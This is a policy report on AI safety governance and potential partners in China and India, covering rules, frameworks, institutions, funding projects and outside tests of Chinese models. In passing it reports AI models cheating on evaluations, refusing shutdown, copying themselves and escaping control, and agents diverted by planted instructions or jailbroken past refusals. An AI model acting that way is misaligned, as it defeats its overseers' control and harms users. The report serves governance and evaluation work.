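Companies must also report cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to do so and ordinary network operators four, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*. An AI agent that broke into a power company's network would presumably trigger the one-hour deadline. A model that deceived its testers inside a laboratory probably wouldn't trigger either deadline, because no network would have suffered an incident.

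China's recent AI rules still do not appear to require companies to test whether a model could help with biological weapons or lead to loss of control before releasing it. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, ban AI partners for minors. Scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found in 2025 that the legislature was in no hurry to pass one.

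### Voluntary texts

The non-binding documents deal with severe risk far more directly. TC260 and CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response centre, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. This version added a principle of trustworthy use and prevention of loss of control. It considers the possibility that an AI system might gather outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It also warns that extremists could extract knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) singles out the growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

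Framework 2.0 also grades risks at five levels, from low to "extremely serious". The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Under that scheme, a moderately capable model that runs a power grid could rank as riskier than a more capable one that drafts letters. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would not account for how either model is used.

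TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the drafters included the CAC's data and technology centre. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, gives the fullest account of the contents outside China. An appendix on AI agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and withdrawing an agent's credentials when it is no longer used. The framework also discusses models that cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down.

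Two other provisions would trouble an American negotiator. Clause 2.1.4(c) classes supply disruption caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI, and an appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to take sides. A foreign partner who endorsed the whole framework would also endorse part of China's case against American chip policy. Working on the agent appendix alone is safer.

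The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in July 2025, is even more detailed. Under it, developers should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment when a model crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, and suspend deployment or development when it crosses a "red line". Researchers at the laboratory then applied the framework to recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. They found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

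An American safety team would recognise this method, because companies such as Anthropic also tie safeguards to capability thresholds. But the framework is not binding, even on the two organisations that wrote it. It would be more useful to persuade a company to adopt one of the framework's red lines and name the person who can stop a release.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures and support research on frontier safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Scott Singer, who saw in this "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. Breaking the commitments carries no legal penalty, so a funder should ask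 each signatory what it has done since signing.

| Text | Legal force | What it offers on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI regulation (2023) | Binding | Little, since its assessments mainly concern political content |
| Incident-reporting rules (2025) | Binding | Deadlines for cyber incidents, whatever caused them |
| AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Safety teams, attack testing, openness |
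| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Voluntary | Yellow and red lines |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary, with official backing | Loss of control, weapons knowledge, limits on agents |

TC260's frameworks are voluntary, but they guide the writing of national standards, which regulators can refer to when they enforce the law. The first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and left out frontier risks. TC260's more recent plans come closer to covering those risks. They include eight proposed standards on agents, with work on six of them due within a year or two, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The proposed standards mostly concern data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, with some attention to limits on autonomy. The next year or two is therefore a good time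 to offer technical help.

### Whether the concern is sincere

Chinese researchers have built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, and have published work on deception, self-replication and defences against malicious retraining. Sceptics suspect that China talks about AI safety to gain status and argue against export controls. The scientists' work is the hardest to explain that way, because it takes skilled people's time and most of it brings Beijing no diplomatic benefit.

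Some also speak as bluntly at home as abroad. At WAIC in 2024, Yao said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". At WAIC a year later, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned that systems which improve themselves might escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has gathered many such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI has an interest in showing that Beijing might agree to a halt, so its collection is evidence that such views exist in China but not of how common they are.

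Officials and executives are harder to judge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in September 2026 the CAC drew attention to loss of control and to AI's role in biological risks. A security centre at Tsinghua University notes that the founders of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to discuss artificial general intelligence and safety evaluation in public. Yet a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That position is also sincere, and many Western officials share it.

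The companies' record is weaker than their promises. Chinese developers publish few results of tests for dangerous abilities, and British testers got past V4-Pro's refusals by asking again, which is a very basic failure. American companies have also had serious failures, but they have usually published more information that outsiders can use to judge them.

China Media Project objects on different grounds, arguing that the Party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the official idea of safety would look unsafe in a freer society. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for protecting the Party's control of information as well as for preventing accidents. A foreign laboratory that agrees to a joint "safety benchmark" without reading the questions may therefore help to test political censorship.

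Diplomatic motives play a part. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation when the US and China discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and that the meeting achieved little. Critics quoted there expect Beijing to use such meetings as cover for complaints about export controls.

The Foreign Ministry's response to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 seems to be only weak evidence for their view. Amodei had combined his appeal for restraint with calls for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, and any Chinese spokesman would have objected to that. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.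 But the question put to him also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

The next day Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Together, his answers suggest that Beijing accepts the danger but rejects an American plan for dealing with it. They give no reason to hope that China would slow down, and Chinese executives have generally not advocated slowing development as a safety measure, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*.

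A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gives the most convincing summary of the Chinese government's position: it has opened AI safety for discussion but hasn't made up its mind. If so, foreign partners should expect willing scientists, cautious officials and sudden changes of tone. They can still start a project that Chinese participants have their own reasons to complete, without first working out what the leadership believes. For example, Chinese companies would want to prevent AI agents from deleting their files even if nobody in Beijing feared human extinction from AI.

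### Choosing a counterpart

A funder should choose a counterpart based on the decision it wants to influence, because the best-known institution is often the wrong one. For example, a foundation might want Chinese companies to test open-weight models before release to see whether they could help someone develop biological weapons.

1. **Name whoever takes the decision.** Here it is the company, unless the CAC makes such tests compulsory.
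2. **Find out who supplies the technical advice.** CAICT tests companies' models and TC260 writes standards. The published lists of drafting organisations show who contributed to a standard, and 26 bodies worked on Framework 3.0, according to OhmyNews.
3. **Read the candidate's recent work in Chinese.** Look for named authors, methods that another team could repeat, and differences from what the candidate tells foreigners in English.
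4. **Ask people who don't depend on the candidate.** At least one should be outside the circle of Concordia and Tsinghua, and one should have worked with the candidate on something that went badly.
5. **Begin with a small task.** Two teams might each run the same harmless test questions on one open-weight model and explain any difference in their scores. They should agree beforehand who must approve publication and how long that will take.

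On this reasoning, the foundation would approach Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT first, then a company willing to try the test. If it wanted to understand Beijing's negotiating position instead, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua would be a better choice.

An institute without technical staff is a poor partner for anything except dialogue. The simplest way to check is to ask to speak to whoever ran its last model evaluation. If the institute offers only a professor of international relations, it may still be good at arranging meetings, but the foundation shouldn't pay it to test models.

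A candidate with no access to decision-makers may produce good papers that no official reads. Photographs with ministers are weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a draft standard that changed after the candidate commented on it, or a company that altered a release on the candidate's advice.

A candidate's freedom to publish is easiest to judge by whether it has published unwelcome findings. Concordia reported in May 2026 that models' safety against loss of control had stagnated. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also reported that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Even a state-affiliated organization can therefore criticize Chinese models, and a candidate that can't show any example of having done so will probably suppress an embarrassing result from a joint project too.

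Few candidates are strong on all these points. Those closer to the regulators have more authority but need more approvals before they publish. A funder can pair a state laboratory that runs the tests with an independent group that reports on the method, provided that both agree at the start to publish the results even if they embarrass a Chinese company.

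## Finding counterparts in India

One ministry makes most of India's AI policy, so a foreign partner needs less time than in China to work out whom to approach. Finding a counterpart with the staff and authority for joint work is harder, because several of the relevant bodies are new and the national safety institute barely exists.

### Who can do what

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), under minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes AI policy and would prepare any AI law. It also runs the IndiaAI Mission, which has Rs 10,372 crore (a little over $1 billion) for computing, models, data and training. Computing takes 44 per cent of the money and Indian foundation models 19 per cent, according to the budget in Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

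The mission changed its leaders in June 2026, when Saurabh Vijay became chief executive and Sudeep Shrivastava chief operating officer, according to *Saurabh Vijay Takes Charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission, Driving AI Ecosystem* (2026). Foreign groups that dealt with Abhishek Singh before the February summit will need to introduce themselves to the new leaders.

In April 2026 MeitY created the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate ministries and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise on technology and policy, according to Mint's *AI governance*. Each sector's regulator still handles enforcement, as the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), has confirmed. The Reserve Bank of India published draft guidelines on model risk in June 2026, and the telecoms regulator proposed incident reporting in October. A funder worried about AI agents that move money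 should therefore talk to people who advise the central bank.

| Body | What it controls | What a foreign partner can realistically ask |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY | AI policy and draft laws | A hearing during public consultations |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised computing, research grants | Computing time for an Indian partner |
| AI Governance and Economic Group | Coordination between ministries | Little directly |
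| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Its own advice | Attention to a short technical paper |
| CERT-In, the computer emergency response team | Standards for security auditors, incident reports | A test that auditors could use |
| Sector regulators | Rules for banks, markets, insurers and telecoms | Comments on drafts |
| National e-Governance Division (NeGD) | Tests of some government AI systems | Shared test methods |
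| Technical universities | Their own research and students | Joint papers, supervision, evaluations |
| Think tanks | Their own papers and events | Introductions, a sense of official thinking |
| Armed forces | What they buy and how they use it | Nothing directly |

CERT-In has more influence than its formal powers suggest. In November 2026 it published 107 pages of guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. It sorts the systems into four tiers, from low to critical, and tells companies to report AI-related breaches within six hours and keep system activity logs for 180 days. The guidelines bind only the auditors on CERT-In's list, but an official quoted in Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* said it was crucial for any large company to pass a security audit. A foreign laboratory with a reliable test of whether an agent stays within its permissions could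 offer it to CERT-In as an audit item, as it might to TC260 in China.

The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras has a centre for responsible AI, CeRAI, whose paper on self-regulation lists loss of control as a factor in classifying risk. BharatGen, a state-funded developer whose text model covers 22 Indian languages, began at IIT Bombay. Think tanks are easier to approach than universities. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in Delhi publishes regularly on AI governance, and The Dialogue, a smaller policy group, defends the government's decision not to rush a law.

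The armed forces want to know whether they can trust the AI systems they buy. Rudra Chaudhuri, who works on an ORF initiative, wrote in Hindustan Times at the start of October 2026 that officers often ask how they can tell whether an Indian-built model suits them. The forces are considering AI for tasks from payroll to targeting, and he argues that the seller shouldn't be the only one to vet a system that may inform the use of force. BharatGen has put two retired deputy service chiefs on its advisory board, though it hasn't said whether it works on defence, according to Free Press Journal's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. A foreign foundation that funded military testing would invite suspicion in Delhi and probably at home. It could still fund public research on test methods, which the forces could use without its involvement.

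NeGD's *AI Safety Researcher* (2026) is one sign of how thinly the government staffs its AI safety work. It advertises a single post at NeGD, the division of MeitY's digital agency that manages online public services. The person hired would attack face-recognition models, check whether AI agents can escape their sandboxes, audit for bias, review contracts and train colleagues. A British or American institute would spread that work over several teams. The researcher would also publish test sets and attack playbooks for others to reuse, which would make them one of the more useful contacts in the government.

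### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Indian officials have described their safety institute as already created, then as on its way, and most recently as an idea under consideration. MeitY announced it in January 2025 with a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office at the ministry would link companies and research institutions across the country. The ministry then issued a call connected with the institute, due 9 June 2025, according to andpurpose.world's *IndiaAI Safety Institute* (2025). In November 2025 S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, wrote that the mission "has instituted" it.

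MeitY advertised for a director of the institute only in May 2026. The post is a contract job in Delhi, and IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) lists settling the institute's scope of work among the duties. In September the mission sought a manager to help with the institute's "institutional design", according to IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026). In an article a few weeks later, Chaudhuri was still urging the government to find a leader of the calibre of the scientists who built India's atomic and space programmes.

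On 7 October Shrivastava said the mission had 13 projects under its Safe and Trusted AI programme and would add more once the institute was formally constituted, according to Ayush's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). By late November officials were telling reporters that an institute was "also being considered", according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*. That may be loose wording, or the government may be considering a firmer legal basis for the institute. Either way, the institute looks like a programme with projects attached that can't yet hire a team or sign an agreement in its own name.

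The 13 projects cover bias mitigation, explainability and deepfake detection. Explainability, or working out why a model gave a particular answer, could also help with severe risks, but the other two subjects concern harms that people in India already suffer. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complains that India has produced no AI safety benchmark of its own. Chaudhuri says that work on Indian benchmarks has begun and the greater need is for a body that can run them, since no Indian organisation exists solely to test the models that reach Indian users.

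For now, a foreign institute that wants a partner should sign with the IndiaAI Mission or a university. It should ask which official will approve publication and whether the agreement would pass to the Indian institute once it exists. One advantage of the delay is that the Indian institute's scope is still undecided, and a new director who has seen a useful joint test of dangerous abilities is more likely to include catastrophic risk in it.

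### The AI Governance Guidelines

In November 2025, MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a committee had worked on since July. The committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from a report for the Reserve Bank of India. They are trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that are understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. "Innovation over restraint" means that, all other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over "cautionary restraint".

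India's general approach under the guidelines is to have sector regulators govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The committee thought existing laws on data, consumers and crime covered many of the risks, and that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. It asked companies to adopt voluntary standards, publish transparency reports and set up complaint procedures, and said some of these measures might become compulsory later.

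The wording on loss of control is firmer. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, lists loss of control among the main risks and recommends "mandating human oversight and safeguards" against it in sensitive and critical sectors. If the electricity regulator adopted this recommendation, a grid operator would have to keep a person in charge of any AI agent that controlled its equipment. Unlike the red lines in the Shanghai framework, the summary doesn't set a point at which a developer should hold back a model.

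The guidelines mostly flag autonomous agents as a problem to address later. Prashant Mali, a lawyer interviewed in Free Press Journal, notes that they list agents, and groups of agents working together, as technologies that may force India to rethink its approach. He wants compulsory evaluation of frontier models, a human override, incident reporting, and clear rules on whether the developer or the user pays for damage.

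The guidelines' method of ranking risks also gives too little weight to rare disasters. The committee wanted a risk framework based on evidence of harm in India, and the official summary advises regulators to prioritise "real and present" harm, or threats to life and livelihood. Deepfakes will rank high by that standard, but an AI system that could help someone make a pathogen will not count until somebody has tried to use it that way. The planned national database of AI incidents could help if it accepted near misses, such as an agent obtaining a password it shouldn't have had but doing no damage. The action plan puts the database in its medium-term phase, so outsiders may still have time to propose a category for such cases.

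### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The organisers divided the work among seven groups, called chakras, only one of which was devoted to safety. Brazil and Japan chaired that group, according to Transformer. The group was due to produce a shared collection of tools for evaluation and bias mitigation, and a global governance framework that was still vague a week before the event.

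Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried that such a broad agenda would dilute what Bletchley had started. Singh replied that the agenda was comprehensive and still included frontier safety, and that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". Miailhe's argument was stronger, because companies had made specific promises at the 2024 Seoul summit to test their models, and few people expected anything comparable from Delhi.

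The wider guest list had some benefits. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy organisation, and Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, thought that AI safety had neglected developing countries. Adams planned to use the summit to launch a research network on AI safety in those countries, with partners including Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group. A foreign funder looking for Indian researchers outside government could start with that network.

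The companies also made promises to the host. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei said in his speech that Anthropic would join the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which he linked to research on AI's economic effects. He offered to give the Indian government more of Anthropic's data on jobs, which is close to what Singh had wanted from all the frontier companies. He also said he would like to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, but India had no obvious body to accept the offer because its institute had not yet been formed.

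### What India wants

Indian officials' first concern is access to models and computing power. The IndiaAI Mission had brought in more than 45,000 graphics processors for shared use by June 2026, but India imports its most advanced chips and relies heavily on American cloud companies. Its own models are still small. EKA-1, which the ministry unveiled in late 2026, has 26 billion parameters and learned from 7.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

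6 × (26 × 10⁹) × (7.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and about one eighty-fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold that some regulators use. Rules that apply only above the threshold would cost Indian developers nothing for now, which may make them easier to accept in Delhi.

Officials also want models that are safe in Indian conditions. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, an AI testing company, argues in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) that tests must account for India's languages, accents, castes and religions. This matters for misuse as well as fairness, though foreign safety groups tend to treat it as a matter of fairness. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply with it in Marathi, and a laboratory that tests only in English wouldn't detect the problem.

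Strategic autonomy, the freedom to deal with rival powers without depending on any of them, explains some Indian choices that might puzzle an American partner. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains, at the February summit. Chaudhuri expects standards to emerge partly from the coalition's working groups. Yet in November 2026 Sarvam, a company that the IndiaAI Mission supports, said it would offer customers the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Krishnan defended the decision and said the government used some of these services itself, according to Aryan's *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (2026). Pax Silica membership therefore doesn't seem to commit India to avoiding Chinese models.

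Indian officials also object to rules that others write without them. After the United States and China agreed on their incident channel, Shrivastava said that India and other countries should take part in any consultation that leads to regulation. Industry experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) rejected the White House accord as a model for India, though they disagreed about whether voluntary promises could be enough. Chaudhuri supports India's claim to a voice but warns that "a voice without evidence carries little weight". A foreign partner can use this argument with officials who find catastrophic risk remote, because test results would strengthen India's position in negotiations whatever those officials think of extinction risk.

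### How the agent incidents changed the debate

In February Singh said that the worst had not happened. By October Shrivastava, from the same mission, was arguing that AI urgently needed proper regulation and guardrails, citing the attack on Hugging Face and the capabilities of Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had also warned of cyberattacks, fraud and interference in elections. None of this persuaded the government to slow down, and it maintains that India's AI effort is about useful applications and that the country has no reason to hold it back.

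The incidents may have done more to change its view of legislation. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), although the guidelines had found a separate law unnecessary a year earlier. The paper was then delayed. In November NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported, from unnamed sources, that the paper might appear in December with 60 days for comment, and that the ministry was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. Officials who spoke to NDTV put more emphasis on using existing laws and filling gaps in them, with new rules on liability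 and testing standards.

Indian specialists disagree mainly about whether to regulate AI models or the ways people use them. Padmanabhuni wants a regulator that can demand tests of frontier systems and delay an unsafe release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the technology company TalentiFi-X, replies that India overwhelmingly uses other countries' models, so a general law would burden start-ups without reaching the developers. He would make rules binding where companies use AI for hiring, credit, insurance or public services, and would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a frontier-scale model.

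EKA-1's size suggests that Mangalwedhe's condition is still far from being met, although Sarvam is working towards a model with a trillion parameters. But Sarvam's new service shows a gap in his scheme. A company that hosts a powerful open-weight model is neither its developer nor its final user, but it can decide which safeguards to add and which customers to refuse. India could require such hosts to test models before offering them, even if it had no power over Moonshot or DeepSeek. A foreign group could usefully help its Indian partners propose this under their own names during the consultation.

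### Three possible first projects

*The costs and times below are rough guesses for planning. They show the relative size of the projects and are not quotations.*

| Project | Cost | Time | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian-language evaluation suite | $180,000 | 9–12 months | Nobody runs the tests after publication |
| Staff exchange, two people each way for six months | $160,000 | 12–15 months, including approvals | Visitors attend meetings and never test a model |
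| Fellowship for ten people | $300,000 a year | 1 year for first papers, 3 years to judge careers | Fellows leave the field or the country |

The evaluation suite might take 500 requests that a well-protected model should refuse and translate them into eight Indian languages. At $15 each, including a check by a second person, the 4,000 translations would cost $60,000. Two engineers and a part-time leader might cost $90,000, and access to models and a security review another $30,000. The team would run every request in English and in translation, and report the difference in refusal rates. If a model refused 95 per cent of the requests in English and 70 per cent in Odia, its developer or an Indian host would have a 25-point gap to close.

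Anthropic is already building Indian-language evaluations with Karya, an Indian data company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, but those measure performance in farming, law and education. A suite on dangerous requests would cover something they don't. The team should keep the most hazardous requests private and publish the scores. It also needs Indian specialists to write some of the requests from scratch, because translated English questions will miss local slang and targets. Before starting, it should get at least one user, such as NeGD or Sarvam, to promise in writing to run the finished tests.

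Staff would learn more from an exchange about how a mature institute works, including things nobody writes down. The cost is modest, but security checks could take months, and the host might still keep visitors away from unreleased models. The IndiaAI Safety Institute also has too few people to send any, so an exchange arranged now would have to use staff from CERT-In, NeGD or a university. They might return to jobs where they couldn't apply what they had learned.

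The fellowship addresses the shortage of people, which limits everything else. Supervisors who know the safety literature are much scarcer than money for students, for whom the IndiaAI Mission has already awarded 686 fellowships across 178 institutions. Half of the $300,000 would therefore go on supervision, computing and a coordinator, and the other half would fund ten stipends of $15,000. Even a good programme may lose its best fellows to California. Their work there would still help to reduce the risk worldwide, but India would be no better able to test a model.

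The evaluation suite is the best place to start, because a university can build it without waiting for the institute, and a foreign funder can pay for it in one grant, subject to the FCRA. If it goes well, the engineers who built it could supervise the first two or three fellows. The exchange should wait until the institute has a director and at least a few technical staff. If no Indian body has used the suite within six months of its completion, the funder should find out why before paying for anything larger.

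## Checking what each country says and does

Anyone choosing a partner or project in China or India relies on claims about what the government requires and what companies do. Many of these claims are wrong, usually because someone has mistaken a plan for a rule or an announced institution for one that already exists.

### Why outsiders misjudge China

Most English-speaking readers see Chinese rules late. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates many of them, and its *Translation Snapshot* (2025) lists the dates. TC260's February 2024 technical document on generative AI was available in English within five weeks. An April 2024 draft standard on training data took 19 months, and China had replaced it with the final version seven months before the English translation appeared.

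Some texts are hard to get in any language. In December 2025 CSET still couldn't find the full text of two standards that China had completed in April, and it thought the standards body had become less transparent. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign universities from its theses and conference papers. Foreign teams should be careful about asking a colleague in China to fetch a restricted document, because the colleague could get into trouble.

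Translators also disagree about *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think tank's white paper on AI used "security", while Jeffrey Ding's newsletter used "Safety/Security" for a similar report in *ChinAI #343*. The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) has "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle, though the Chinese has *anquan* in both places. Someone who compares two translations may mistake a different translator's word choice for a change in Beijing's policy.

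A reader can't learn from either English word what a particular test measures. Under a standard in force since November 2025, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and cover 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, according to China Media Project. One set of sample questions treats some academic research and public art as possible extremism. TC260's document of February 2024 also has rules on political content, but *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) points out that the document tells providers to be careful with models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. Quoting only the political rules or only the warning about these models will misrepresent the document.

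Official texts also mix hopes with obligations. TC260 wrote that its first framework should "promote consensus and coordinated efforts", which is the language of a proposal. National standards are easier to classify, because mandatory ones have the prefix GB and recommended ones GB/T. But a recommended standard can still matter if the CAC uses it to judge companies.

Finally, English speakers depend on a few interpreters. Ding's readers vote on what he translates, and they chose the report in *ChinAI #343* by a large majority. Voting is a sensible way to use one translator's time, but it favours documents that interest people who follow AI. A procurement notice is unlikely to win the vote, although it might be the best evidence that a laboratory has money for safety tests.

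### Announcements and institutions in India

Indian ministries publish their main AI policies in English, so outsiders can usually read the original. Outsiders still make mistakes because officials announce bodies long before those bodies have staff. In August 2026, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former American diplomat, proposed joint tests of Chinese models with allied governments' "AI evaluation bodies", including India's. At the time, India's safety institute was still working out its own structure.

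Vacancy notices, tenders and budget lines are more reliable than press releases. But the lack of an institute doesn't mean that nobody in India works on testing, since NeGD and CERT-In both do.

### What people in both countries believe

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin made the best-known comparison of Chinese and American expert opinion on AI risk. They searched in Chinese for "artificial general intelligence" and used the results to choose further terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured statements by officials and by senior academics who advise them. For the United States, they followed a similar procedure. They found that experts in both countries had expressed concern about runaway self-improvement and systems that escape human control.

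Wasil and Durgin looked only for people who acknowledged extreme risks, and said they weren't trying to describe the debate over how likely those risks were. Their collection shows that some influential Chinese experts acknowledge extreme risks, but not how many do. Someone who searched only for dismissive statements could have filled an equally long paper. The American half also drew mainly on policymakers and testimony to government bodies, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

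Surveys avoid part of this problem, because the researcher doesn't choose the answers.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, 2024 | Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% agreed, 7.5% disagreed |
| A Chinese sample questioned by Zeng Yi's research centre | Should an ethics and safety framework be compulsory for large models in social services? | 91% in favour |
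| Chinese and American respondents in Stanford's 2026 AI Index | Is AI more beneficial than harmful? | Over 85% of Chinese said yes, under 45% of Americans |
| Chinese public, University College London, 2026 | Will AI reduce job openings? | Under 10% worried |

The first two rows come from the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The students were less keen on pausing AI development than Americans, 51 to 61 per cent of whom supported a pause in two 2023 polls. But those polls covered all American adults, and students at China's two most famous universities have unusually good prospects in an AI boom. The 91 per cent in favour of compulsory rules suggests that many Chinese people like AI and also want the government to control it. A campaigner could use these results to argue either that China is complacent or that it is ready for regulation.

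The Stanford figures reported in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* are also easy to misread. The article argues that people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s may welcome AI eagerly because they are afraid of being left behind, so their fear can look like optimism from outside. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. The survey question behind South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* was about employment, so the low level of worry doesn't show how people feel about loss of control.

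Neither country seems to have a recent, representative survey of its AI researchers on loss of control, and India appears to lack even an equivalent of the student survey. Surveying India's top researchers would be cheap. The Economist counted only 28 working in the country, so one interviewer could speak to nearly all of them in a few months.

### Outside tests of Chinese models

American government testers have produced the most detailed public evidence on Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task.

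For its later reports CAISI combined many benchmarks into one score, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. In CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 3^2.3, or 12.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

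V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

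| Model tested | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | With a common trick for evading safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About 8 months behind | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in cyber | Refused most openly malicious cyber questions but none of 10 tasks in building exploits |
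| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with Britain) | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

Chinese readers can object that their country's main rival ran these tests. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the 2025 results as a comparison with "adversary AI" and said "American AI dominates". Politics also affects what the public sees. The former diplomat in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecisive leaders at the Commerce Department left the results unpublished for months. He favours restrictions on Chinese models, so he had little reason to invent a story that makes the American testing programme look bad.

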